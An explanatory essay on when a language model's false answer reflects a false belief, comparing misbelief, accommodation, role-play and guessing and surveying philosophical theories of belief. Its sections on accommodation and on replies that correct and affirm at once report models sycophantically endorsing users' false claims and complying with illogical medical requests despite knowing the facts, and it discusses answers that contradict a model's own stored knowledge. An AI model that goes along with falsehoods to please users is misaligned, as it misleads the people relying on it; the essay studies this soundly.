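# What would count as a language model holding a false belief

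## A false answer and the states that could lie behind it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text, and some of what they write is false. Researchers mostly call these false answers "hallucinations", a term that covers an invented court case, a wrong date and a summary that doesn't match its source. Calling an answer a hallucination doesn't settle whether the model was mistaken in anything like the way a person can be. Philosophers and computer scientists now ask when, if ever, a false answer expresses a false belief held by the model, and what evidence would show that it does.

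Suppose a user writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. What is it?" and the model answers "Sydney", though the capital is Canberra. A person who gave this answer might be wrong about Australia, might know better but be too polite to correct a friend, or might have no idea and repeat the only suggestion on offer. People also use models to write fiction and to answer questions from pasted documents, and either task can produce a false sentence from a model that has Australia's capital right. The psychologists' "false-belief task" tests whether a child or a model can keep track of what another person wrongly believes, not whether the child or model holds a false belief. PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* reports that models often lack this ability.

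### How a model comes to answer "Sydney"

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) briefly describes how a language model produces text, and the question about Sydney requires little more detail than that. The model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After the user's question, "Canberra" might get 60 per cent and "Sydney" 35 per cent (the figures are invented). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

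The probability a model gives to "Sydney" can come from its weights or its context. The weights are the billions of numbers set by training. They stay the same from one conversation to the next and contain whatever the model has learned about Australia. The context is all the text in front of the model at that moment: the user's message, earlier turns, pasted documents, and usually a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company running the chatbot places before the conversation ("You are a friendly travel assistant"). A new conversation starts with the same weights and none of the old context, unless the product adds notes from earlier ones. An experimenter can therefore ask a model the same question a thousand times, and each time it will have no memory of the earlier attempts. The model is in a neutral condition when the question comes in a new conversation with no hint,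 role or document that favours an answer. In this example, the context would contain only the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of passages in a vast collection of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the passages are true. The collection includes atlases, but also forum posts by people who have mixed up Sydney and Canberra, and novels with ignorant characters. The second phase trains the model on human preferences. People rate several answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the ones they favoured more probable. People tend to like being agreed with, and Herrmann and Levinstein remark that these methods make models "better at telling users what they want to hear".

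Because the model computes probabilities, a single answer is one of several it could have given. Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) generated six answers to each question, one by taking the most probable token at every step and five with some randomness. They counted the model as knowing the right answer if all six contained it and as not knowing it if none did, and they left out the cases in between. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it doesn't help much with a model that answers "Sydney" two times in six.

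Researchers can also examine a model's internal computation. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from the activations alone, such as whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about. Even if a probe can sort true sentences from false ones, it may not have found anything the model itself uses.

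### Five explanations of one word

The answer may express a misbelief, which is a false belief the model holds rather than a false statement it merely produces. In the simplest case, the user offers no opinion. She starts a new conversation, asks for the capital of Australia and gets "Sydney". She gets the same answer when she asks in French and when she asks where the Australian parliament sits. How much of this consistency a false belief requires depends partly on one's theory of belief.

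Accommodation is making a false claim, or going along with one, because the user or the conversation invites it, without believing it to be true. In this variant, the model answers "Canberra" to the neutral question but "Sydney" when the user says "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney". Endorsing a user's false claim that the model would reject if asked neutrally is usually called sycophancy, or factual sycophancy to distinguish it from flattery. The term describes the behaviour without specifying the state behind it. Northeastern University, reporting on research into such deference, says the models "quickly shifted their beliefs" to match the user's. If that is literally true, the model comes to believe that Sydney is the capital, and its answer expresses a false belief, though a short-lived one. Experiments on deference to users bear on which description is right.

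In narrative continuation, the model states a falsehood because it fits the story, role or style of the text it is continuing. For example, a user asks for a scene in which a schoolboy who has never opened an atlas must name the capital of Australia, and the boy says "Sydney". Nobody would blame the model for that answer, but the cases that matter are those where the story is less obvious. Simhi and colleagues built a setting close to this. Their prompt, which contained typing errors, introduced two students facing a hard test. Alice is the smarter one, while Bob needs only half marks and will try his best. Alice asks the questions and Bob answers. Three small models failed 4 to 14 per cent of the time in this setting, depending on the model and the question set, on questions they had previously got right six times out of six.

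The comparison setting weakens the impression of a model playing a mediocre student. There, the prompt asked only for factual and precise answers, without mentioning Alice or Bob, and the same models still failed on 4 to 12 per cent. Most of the "Bob" errors could therefore be slips that almost any change of wording would have produced. One of the models correctly put the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, then moved it to the Pacific when the prompt urged it to be factual, although no user had suggested the Pacific. Slips like this fit none of the five explanations, and they are common enough that we should always suspect one when a model gives a single wrong answer.

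A model overweights context when it gives a claim in the prompt more weight, relative to what it learned in training, than the support for that claim warrants. Suppose a user pastes in a hotel brochure that calls Sydney "the nation's capital" and then asks what the capital of Australia is. The model learned "Canberra" from a great many sources but answers "Sydney" because of the brochure. Following the context is often right. If the document were a credible notice that Australia had moved its capital last month, "Sydney" would be a good answer, and this is called in-context updating. The two can look identical from outside because the difference is in how reliable the document is.

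The closest experiment is again by Simhi and colleagues, who put three questions with wrong answers before the real question (one gave helium as the element with the symbol H, for example). The failure rate on questions whose answers the models knew rose to between 11 and 24 per cent. But the wrong answers were to other questions, so they gave the models no reason to change their answer to the real one. The models may have just continued the pattern of a quiz with wrong answers, so the result fits narrative continuation about as well as it fits overweighting.

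Last, the model may be guessing. It has learned nothing that strongly favours one answer, so it produces a plausible one. Sydney is the Australian city mentioned most often in text, so a model that had learned little about Australia would probably name it as the capital. If we sampled the model's answer repeatedly, we would expect to see Melbourne as well, and occasionally Canberra.

Guesses and misbeliefs are easy to confuse. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the correct answer stored and by how certain its output is. It labels a confident error an "uninformed guess" when the model lacks the correct answer, and allows that such an error may come from memorised misinformation or from confident fabrication. Memorised misinformation is about the best candidate for a misbelief, whereas confident fabrication is a bluff. Certainty does not help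 much in telling guesses from misbeliefs, since *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that answer wrongly with high certainty although they have the right answer.

Telling a model that it may say "I don't know" does help. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took trivia questions that two models had got wrong and asked them again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. About 36 per cent of the errors stayed wrong and confident throughout. When the researchers added an instruction allowing "I don't know" as an answer, only 4 per cent did, and nearly all the other persistent errors became expressions of uncertainty. A single hedge under any of the conditions was enough to move an error out of the confident class. Even so, much of what looked like firm error seems to have come from prompts that didn't give the models the option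 of saying they didn't know.

For one claim at one moment, the five definitions rule out three pairs. Misbelief excludes accommodation, because accommodation means not holding the claim true. It also excludes guessing, because a guessing model has no settled view. Overweighting excludes guessing too, because the model must have learned something for the document to outweigh. The other seven pairs are possible, and some are ordinary. A model that knows nothing about Australia may take the user's word that the answer is Sydney, which is both accommodation and guessing. This is arguably sensible, since a stranger's opinion is better than none. Role-play at a user's request combines accommodation with narrative continuation.

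Overweighting can even produce a misbelief, because it is a way a model can come to hold one. Whether it has done so may depend on whether one ascribes the belief to the trained model or to this one conversation with it. After the brochure, the conversation might treat Sydney as the capital throughout, while a new one still gives Canberra. Misbelief can coincide with narrative continuation in some cases but not others. If a model that believed Sydney was the capital said so in a confident travel guide, the statement would be an instance of both. But if someone asked that model for a schoolboy's wrong answer, it would have to name another city, because it would think Sydney was correct.

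### Accommodation in linguistics

The word "accommodation" comes from the study of presupposition, the part of a sentence's content that the speaker takes for granted. "When did Sydney become the capital of Australia?" presupposes that it did. According to *Accommodation Again*, a speaker who sincerely uses such a sentence assumes the presupposed claim is already common ground, accepted by both sides and not up for discussion. Often it isn't, and the hearer accepts it without comment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accommodation as an adjustment of the hearer's knowledge state.

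The linguist's notion of accommodation is stronger than the one defined above, because the linguist's hearer typically comes away believing that the speaker has a dog, while the accommodating model produces the claim without holding it true. A hearer can also accommodate an assumption without noticing it. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people who know that it was Noah answer "two". Kim and colleagues use this old finding as a model for errors of inattention.

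Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, tested how language models cope with presuppositions that are plainly false. Every prompt placed a German party leader at a rival party's conference, doing something there, and asked a yes-or-no question that took this for granted. One asked whether the right-wing AfD resented the language course that its co-leader Tino Chrupalla had held at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The researchers varied

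- the word or construction that carries the presupposition (23 of them, such as "regret", "resent" and "during"),
- its setting in a question, a negation or a "possibly",
- the activity, either likely (a speech) or unlikely (karaoke, a magic show),
- the pairing of parties, in eight combinations.

That makes 1,104 prompts in German, and each of three models answered each prompt three times. Seven annotators sorted the replies by hand, with substantial agreement.

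| Model | Accommodated the falsehood | Unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 6.0% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.5% | 6.1% | 2.4% |

These models are old and two of them are small, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. It is more interesting that GPT-4o accommodated 18 per cent of the likely scenarios but only 2 per cent of the unlikely ones. It also accommodated more often when the two parties were politically close, at 20 per cent for the Left and the Social Democrats against 5 per cent for the Left and the AfD. People behave similarly, according to the linguistic work that Sieker and colleagues draw on. A hearer will accept without question that a stranger has a dog, but not that the stranger has a penguin.

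But a model that did not know the answer would show the same pattern. Whether a Social Democrat once spoke at a CDU conference is obscure, and a model without any record of it has less reason to object to a speech than to a magic show. The experiment has no neutral condition in which the researchers ask directly whether the event took place, so "accommodated" describes only how the reply treated the falsehood, which could reflect either deference or ignorance. Politeness alone doesn't explain every reply either. Llama answered yes to the question about the language course and added that some AfD members had criticised it as cooperation with a party they reject. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) has since used the linguistic notion of accommodation to explain why models leave users' harmful beliefs unchallenged.

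### Replies that correct and affirm at once

Sorting whole replies into "accommodated" and "rejected" also works poorly because many replies do both. A model might write that Sydney is an excellent starting point and that plenty of people would agree, then mention a few lines later that the federal parliament sits in Canberra.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2,685 false statements in five languages, taken from a set of exam questions. In some prompts, the user asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student wanted related search terms or a professor wanted papers. The researchers labelled phrases within each reply, rather than the whole reply, as explicit refutation, indirect pushback (such as "an oversimplification"), praise or confirmation. When the user wanted search terms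 or papers, 65.3 per cent of replies contained some pushback and 29.4 per cent mixed pushback with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mixed share was 60.1 per cent.

Most of the models also pushed back less in these conversations than when asked directly, and less against a claim credited to a textbook than against one credited to a friend. The same model could identify the falsehood and still leave it uncorrected. This pattern fits accommodation, and here the replies can be compared with answers to a near-neutral question. A phrase like "excellent starting point" is therefore poor evidence that a model believes the claim it praises, especially when it corrects the claim in the same reply. Silence is also weak evidence, because a user who asks for search terms has not asked whether the claim is true.

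Readers do not reliably notice the correction. In the same study, 300 people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation with no affirmation reliably lowered accuracy ratings, and even then fewer than half of the participants' ratings were "inaccurate". With indirect pushback alone, the share was under 30 per cent. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback shifted ratings significantly, and the study leaves open why.

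### Why the cause matters

The remedy for a false answer depends on which state lies behind it. Simhi and colleagues put a sentence in front of each prompt asking for answers that are "entirely factual and precise", whatever problems the text might contain. Depending on the model and setting, this corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but only 1 to 3 per cent of those they made without knowing it. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap across seven published methods that rely on signs of uncertainty. Among the errors they flagged, these methods corrected about 30 per cent of those that some rewording would also have fixed, and 4 per cent of those that no rewording would have fixed. Methods that fetch outside information corrected roughly 20 per cent of the latter group.

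Stubborn errors are by definition the ones that persist under rewording, which could make the result circular. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, and that the difference also appears for methods that involve no rewording. The reply seems adequate. Neither study separates stubborn errors into misbeliefs and gaps in knowledge, which probably call for different treatment too. Both require supplying the correct fact, but for a misbelief that fact must also override the false answer already in the weights.

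A model that accommodates a falsehood usually already has the facts it needs to object. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports on models that had this information but still complied with illogical medical requests, so teaching them more pharmacology would not help. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested a much smaller intervention, proposed by Cheng and colleagues, that makes the model's output begin with "Wait a minute". The phrase adds no information, but it raised the rate of pushback. For some models in English, the rate rose to the level they reached when asked directly whether the statement was true. Some of the increase came from models objecting to true statements.

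What we can accuse the model of also depends on why it gave the false answer. Calling "Sydney" a lie implies that the model believed something else, presumably "Canberra", when it answered. If it believed Sydney was the capital, the answer was an honest mistake. If it was guessing, the answer was closer to a bluff, and if it was writing a schoolboy's line in a story, it wasn't asserting anything. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues adopt an older distinction between untruthful answers, which are merely false, and dishonest ones, which contradict the model's own "beliefs". They then apply "dishonest" to any error that contradicts what the model has stored. This is too broad, because it would include the misplaced Java Trench, and a person who misspeaks is not lying. Lying also requires some intention to mislead, which a contrary belief does not establish by itself. But an answer can't be a lie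 without a contrary belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein give detecting deception as one of the main reasons to measure what models believe.

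## What belief is, and how it differs from acceptance and pretence

A model's answer can contradict its beliefs only if it has beliefs, and philosophers disagree about what belief is, even in people. Those who write about language models mostly use representational, dispositional or interpretivist accounts. Under all three, a person who is simply wrong about Australia's capital has a false belief, but a chatbot that answers "Sydney" might have one under some accounts and not others.

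### Three accounts of a false belief

Representationalists take a belief to be a state inside the believer that represents a way the world might be and plays a certain role in the believer's mind. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, takes his version from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In this version, an attitude involves a thinker, a proposition, a structure in the thinker's mind that means the proposition, and the general role that structure plays there. If Bob believes that coffee is acidic and Jennifer only hypothesises it, their attitudes have the same content but differ because that content plays a different role in each mind.

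In a language model, the structure would be some pattern in the weights or activations. The model would have the false belief if a pattern meant that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model used it the way it uses the pattern that means Paris is the capital of France. Finding the content inside the model wouldn't show this, since a model has to represent "Sydney is the capital" in some way just to process the user's message. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a claim an AI system represents could be a belief, a goal, a probability or a supposition.

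Chalmers also distinguishes dispositional beliefs from occurrent ones. A sleeping person still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France, though she isn't thinking about it. An occurrent belief, or judgment, is one that is active at the moment. In a neural network, the weights would hold the dispositional beliefs and the activations the occurrent ones. So a model's weights could favour Canberra as the capital of Australia while its activations, in a conversation with an insistent user, represent Sydney as the capital. Representationalists who ask what this model believes must specify whether they mean the state of its weights or of its activations.

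Dispositionalists hold that believing that Sydney is the capital consists in being ready to say so, to look for the parliament there, to correct people who say Canberra, and so on, however the brain or program is built. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that many dispositionalists think such a pattern can't be described without mentioning desires. For example, someone who thinks the parliament is in Sydney will travel there only if she wants to see it. Eric Schwitzgebel, who calls his version superficialism, holds that the facts about belief are facts about actual and possible behaviour and conscious experience, together with some passing states of thought that he explains in the same terms.

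Schwitzgebel thinks that language models may soon have beliefs, or may already have them, if behaviour is all that counts. The question is harder if conscious experience counts too, because a person who believed that Sydney was Australia's capital would feel surprised on reading that the parliament sits in Canberra, and nobody knows how to check whether a model feels anything. Dispositionalists can easily account for a model that answers "Sydney" two times in six. They can say that it has some of the dispositions that make up the belief and lacks others, and they don't have to suppose that there is a further fact about what it really believes.

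Interpretivists start from the task of making sense of someone. According to *AI Wellbeing*, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can suitably interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and must work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence. For both philosophers, the correct beliefs to attribute to someone are those in the best overall interpretation.

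How good an interpretation is depends partly on how well it balances simplicity and accuracy. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) contrasts a falling apple with a person buying coffee. Explaining the apple's fall by a desire to reach the ground is about as simple as explaining it by gravity, but it predicts less accurately in other circumstances. We could explain the purchase by the buyer's cell biology, but that is far more complicated than saying she wants coffee, and the extra accuracy doesn't justify the complexity. Suppose a model says that Australia's capital is Sydney, but only after a user has suggested it. Then "it believes the capital is Canberra and tends to agree with people" predicts more of its answers than "it believes the capital is Sydney". If the model says "Sydney" unprompted and plans trips there to visit parliament, a false belief explains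 its behaviour better.

A model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia in every language, task and conversation, even though some pattern inside it marks the claim as false. Dispositionalists and followers of Davidson would say it believes that Sydney is the capital. A representationalist seems free to deny this, but must then explain why the inner mark counts as a belief when it never changes anything the model does. Since representationalists care about what a state does as well as its content, I suspect they will disagree with the others about real cases less often than the theory suggests. The bigger practical difference is over evidence, because a representationalist has a reason to examine the model's internals even when its behaviour looks clear.

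### Reasons to doubt that models believe anything

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that the better models mimic human language, the more human-like people think they are, and that words such as "believes" and "thinks" encourage this. He argues that a bare model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction" (quoted in Herrmann and Levinstein). If he is right, "Sydney" was a probable next word, and the sentence about Australia is false but the model doesn't hold a false belief.

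Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses what a system is trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Natural selection favoured people for leaving descendants rather than for having true beliefs, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them leave descendants. Predicting text about Australia might likewise be easier for a model that represents facts about Australia. I think the reply is right, but it shows only that a model trained to predict text could track the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge this, and allow that models may turn out to have no belief-like states at all.

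Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, try to show more. They collect five conditions from theories of mental representation and argue that language models meet every one:

- their internal states carry information about the world,
- those states help to cause what the model does,
- reasoning with them follows patterns familiar from everyday psychology,
- their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent,
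- and a selective process, here training, gave them their ability to carry information.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It mostly produced legal moves, though nobody had given it the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers then trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Memorising the games could not account for this, because Othello has far too many positions.

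That is good evidence that predicting sequences can produce representations of something other than the sequences. It's less clear how much we can infer from it about Sydney, because the position on an Othello board follows strictly from the moves, whereas a training collection contains contradictory claims about Australia, some of them in fiction. Goldstein and Levinstein also think that belief requires both representation and a stable disposition to act. They call the evidence for such a disposition inconclusive, though they find the behaviour of models in games suggestive.

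False representations raise a further problem for the first condition on Goldstein and Levinstein's list. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given that state, it is certain to be so. No state can carry the information that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it isn't. Dretske allowed for mistakes by tying what a state represents to the information it carried at the end of a learning period, so the state can misrepresent things later. This doesn't obviously help with a model that learned the error during training, since none of its states ever carried that information. Goldstein and Levinstein mention weaker definitions, on which a state need only make a claim more probable, and these leave more room for false belief.

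Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has a meaning within a game of make-believe that its users play. They can still learn from it, much as people learn from scientific instruments. In the game, the chatbot has told us that Sydney is the capital. Outside the game it has told us nothing, and calling it mistaken would be like calling a thermometer mistaken for reading two degrees high. This view covers only the output, not the model's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein say they are mainly interested in those states, so one could accept both Mallory's view of the text and their view of the internal states.

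Role-play accounts are a middle position between denying that language models have a psychology and granting that they do. When asked what made it anxious, a GPT model wrote that public speaking made its heart race and its palms sweat. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) uses this example to show why describing a model as playing a character is appealing, and it classifies the accounts that do so. On the simulator view, which the paper credits to Shanahan and colleagues, a model's replies belong to a character roughly as lines in a play do. Hamlet kills Polonius because he mistakes him for Claudius, but the actor doesn't share this false belief. On this view, a language model has no actor with beliefs of his own behind the role, although Berger and Dung add that Shanahan has since suggested a milder reading.

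Supporters of the persona selection view, by contrast, propose a mechanism. They think that models learn to represent many characters' beliefs and traits in pretraining, and that later training favours one character, the helpful assistant. They leave open whether the model itself also has beliefs. Other researchers treat role-play as something models do only in certain situations. For example, a model told that it was a secret agent addressed the user as "Mr. President", which looks like fiction-writing, not an attempt to deceive.

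If a model answers "Sydney", a simulator theorist would say that only the assistant character is mistaken. Someone who thinks models role-play only occasionally would first look for signs of a story and, finding none, might ascribe the mistake to the model. Berger and Dung see two obstacles to testing such claims. First, an excellent role-player behaves, by definition, much like the believer it plays, and even a belief-like pattern in the activations could represent the character's belief. Second, "role-play" is a metaphor, and people who use it often don't say what it predicts. These obstacles make it harder to decide who or what holds a belief, which depends as much on coherence across conversations as on theory.

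### Quasi-belief

A programmer may want to know whether a model takes itself to be writing for Linux or Windows, because the answer affects which libraries it will call. She doesn't need a theory of mind to find out, and Chalmers offers a term for such purposes in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-believes a claim if one can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes the claim. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only to fix the meaning of a new word. Saying that a model quasi-believes Sydney to be the capital of Australia therefore leaves open whether it really believes this.

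Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we must eventually find out whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. His test case is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' sentences into questions. One could say ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about the person typing, but the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel to him like a difference of degree.

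I don't think ELIZA is much of a problem for the definition. Its rules explain everything it does, so attributing a desire to it predicts nothing new, just as with the apple. Congdon's wider point still stands. Quasi-belief may not be enough to determine whether a model deserves blame for a falsehood, but it is enough to decide what to expect from the model next and how to correct it.

Another worry is that models behave too erratically to be interpreted in this way. Chalmers answers that a core of consistency is enough, and that a model may lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where it is inconsistent. So a model that wavers between Sydney and Canberra as Australia's capital may quasi-believe neither. This usefully allows us to distinguish guessing from belief.

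The difference between misbelief and accommodation mostly survives if we speak only of quasi-beliefs. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney, and the model answers "Sydney". One interpretation gives the model the quasi-belief that Sydney is the capital and a quasi-desire to be accurate. Another gives it the quasi-belief that Canberra is the capital and a quasi-desire to agree. Any single answer will fit more than one such pair because behaviour depends on both belief and desire, which is why dispositionalists refuse to define belief without desire. But the two interpretations predict different behaviour elsewhere. Only the agreeable model should say "Canberra" when nobody has offered an opinion, or switch to Melbourne for a user who suggests Melbourne.

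The difference between pretence and quasi-belief disappears only when no behaviour in any situation would reveal it. On Chalmers's view, as Berger and Dung describe it, this depends on how persistent, or "sticky", a character is. A model that never drops a character realises that character rather than merely playing it, and has the character's quasi-beliefs as its own. A pretence about Sydney that nothing could interrupt would therefore be a quasi-belief about Sydney, though a representationalist might still find a difference inside the model. How sticky the behaviour has to be is unsettled, and this matters for factual sycophancy. A model that follows a user's error throughout one conversation and drops it in the next is consistent if one ascribes quasi-beliefs to each conversation, but inconsistent if one ascribes them to the trained model.

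Even someone who thinks that all model behaviour is role-play can distinguish false belief from pretence. Audiences can easily tell that Hamlet is mistaken about who is behind the curtain but only pretending to be mad, though both states belong to a character. An assistant character can likewise believe something false about Australia, or just say it to humour the user.

### Acceptance in a context

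Accommodation closely resembles something people do in everyday life, which Michael Bratman calls acceptance in a context. For example, a builder drawing up a budget may assume that every material will cost the top of the quoted range, though she expects to pay less. She reasons seriously from this assumption, without pretending or lying. In a passage that Van Leeuwen quotes, Bratman says beliefs supply a "default cognitive background" for planning that doesn't vary with context. People adjust that background for a particular piece of practical reasoning, and they accept in that context whatever they then take as given.

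L. J. Cohen drew a related distinction between belief, which is a disposition to feel that something is true when the matter comes up, and acceptance, which is a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept her client's innocence for the purposes of a trial without feeling that he is innocent. On Cohen's account, we decide what to accept, whereas belief is involuntary. Both ideas are hard to apply to language models. Nobody has a good test for whether a model feels that something is true, and "deciding" to go along with a user may have no clear meaning for a system that samples its next word.

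Bratman's version applies more easily to language models, and it shows that a model can accommodate a user's error in its reasoning as well as its words. Suppose that, after the user's remark about Sydney, the model plans a week's travel for her and puts the visit to the federal parliament on the day she spends in Sydney. The error now guides several steps of reasoning, which would be strong evidence that the model isn't merely repeating the claim. But the builder also reasons from her top prices without believing them. If the model puts the parliament in Canberra for the next user, it had at most accepted the claim for that conversation. So reasoning from an error within one context doesn't show whether the model believes it or only accepts it.

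### Van Leeuwen's marks of factual belief

Acceptance is one of several attitudes that can share a belief's content. Van Leeuwen developed his theory to separate ordinary factual beliefs from religious ones, which he thinks are a different attitude, "religious credence". In one of his examples, anthropologists report that the Vezo of Madagascar treat their ancestors as powerful when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but speak of death as total annihilation in other contexts. One can reject his view of religion and still use his description of factual belief, because he also contrasts factual belief with imagining, hypothesis and assumption.

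Van Leeuwen argues that guiding action isn't enough to make a state a belief. Benny, for example, misses his mother, imagines that his teddy bear is her, and hugs it. His imagining combines with his desire to produce the hug, just as a belief would. Van Leeuwen therefore adds three marks of belief.

The first is independence of practical setting, which means that a factual belief guides behaviour in every practical setting where its content is relevant. Someone's beliefs about Napoleon don't normally affect how she orders pizza, but they would if the shop gave a discount for answering questions about him. If she merely imagines that she is Napoleon, she won't claim to be him to get the discount. Beliefs also remain active during pretence. In one experiment, adults played at picnics with children and then really bit into the Playdough "cookie". The children were surprised, which suggests that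 they had believed all along that it was Playdough.

Factual beliefs also govern other attitudes. If you imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat, you will probably also imagine it sinking, because you believe that it is marble and that marble sinks. When children watched a teddy bear "pour" imaginary milk and then had to dry the floor, they reliably wiped the spot directly underneath, though the experimenter hadn't indicated where it was. The influence doesn't run the other way, so imagining the *David* sinking doesn't make you believe that it is at the bottom of the sea. The same is true of hypotheses. A chemist who hypothesises that a reaction produces acetylene, and believes that acetylene burns, will hypothesise that the reaction produces something flammable, but she won't believe it until she has tested it.

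Van Leeuwen defines governance as a relation between whole classes of attitudes. One class governs another if it supplies the background for inferences from members of the other class to new members of that class. A single claim therefore can't govern by itself, but we can test whether the claim about Sydney behaves like a member of the governing class. We could ask a model for a story about a new French ambassador to Australia, without naming a city in the request. If the ambassador reports to an embassy in Sydney, the model has used the false claim to fill in a detail, though the story didn't call for it. If the model says "Sydney" only in the voice of the ignorant schoolboy, the claim shouldn't affect other stories in this way.

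The last mark of belief is vulnerability to evidence. A visitor who thinks that Germany uses the Deutschmark loses the belief on seeing euros, without choosing to. Van Leeuwen counts an attitude as vulnerable if it tends to disappear involuntarily when it conflicts with perception, when the person realises that it leads to a contradiction, or when it doesn't fit with other vulnerable attitudes. People also revise hypotheses in response to evidence, but they can choose whether to do so.

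Critics of the marks point to plain factual beliefs that lack them. Neil Levy argues that factual beliefs are often as sensitive to context as religious ones. The question about Moses and the ark seems to be an example, because people's belief about Noah doesn't guide their answer. Van Leeuwen makes an exception for "performance errors" such as forgetting, which is reasonable, but one could call almost any failure a slip. With a model, at least, a researcher can repeat the question many times to see whether the failure is occasional.

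The claim that factual belief is vulnerable to evidence faces harder cases. Van Leeuwen cites Stephen Stich and Mark Johnston, who argue from human irrationality and self-deception that belief need not be rational. A father who has seen all the evidence that his son stole may still believe him honest. Van Leeuwen answers that "belief" covers more than one attitude, and that rational influence can be typical of factual belief even if other influences exist. He also concedes that the intuitive beliefs of folk physics and folk biology have the other two marks of factual belief but not this one. He describes factual belief as a cluster of properties that usually occur together, though some cases have only some of them. On this view, an error that lacks one mark is a doubtful case of false belief, but it may still be one.

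### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

Van Leeuwen describes what belief does in a person, while Herrmann and Levinstein ask what a researcher should look for in a machine. They look for a representation of truth inside the model, a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its output. They grant that many theories of belief don't require such a mechanism, but they have a practical reason for looking for one.

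We can learn a lot about people's beliefs from their choices. If someone can choose between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows, her choice reveals which she thinks more likely. A model can't collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether models have the preferences from which decision theorists reconstruct beliefs. Models also don't share our evolutionary or cultural history. But researchers can read every number in a model, change one and see how the output changes, and restart from exactly the same state as often as they like. Part of this argument is out of date. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that models do no long-term planning, whereas Berger and Dung describe systems that increasingly act competently outside language. Behavioural evidence is therefore less scarce than it was, though researchers still benefit from their access to the model.

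"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four criteria for calling a representation belief-like. Accuracy requires that most of what the representation marks as true is true, on questions where the model should know the answer. Coherence requires that the statements it marks as true fit together logically, and that rewording a statement doesn't change how it is marked. Uniformity requires that researchers can read the representation in the same way across different subjects. Use requires that the model relies on it in the role of a belief. All four criteria come in degrees. The more fully a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to treat it as belief-like, so there is no need to find a point at which belief begins.

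"Helpful" here means helpful to researchers as well. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is a pragmatic requirement, and that what counts as high uniformity depends on the measuring techniques available. This seems to me the weakest part of the framework when it is used to judge whether a model is in error, because whether a model was mistaken last year shouldn't depend on what this year's probes can detect. The requirement is less objectionable as a guide to which representations are worth studying.

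The two lists overlap only in part:

| Van Leeuwen's mark | Nearest criterion | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of practical setting | Use, uniformity | Uniformity is about subjects, such as cities or numbers, and not about settings, such as a quiz or a story |
| Governance of other attitudes | Coherence, use | Coherence is about claims fitting together; governance is about what fills the gaps in stories and hypotheses |
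| Vulnerability to evidence | None | Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change over time |
| None | Accuracy | Van Leeuwen's factual beliefs can be false, and he sets no overall standard of accuracy |

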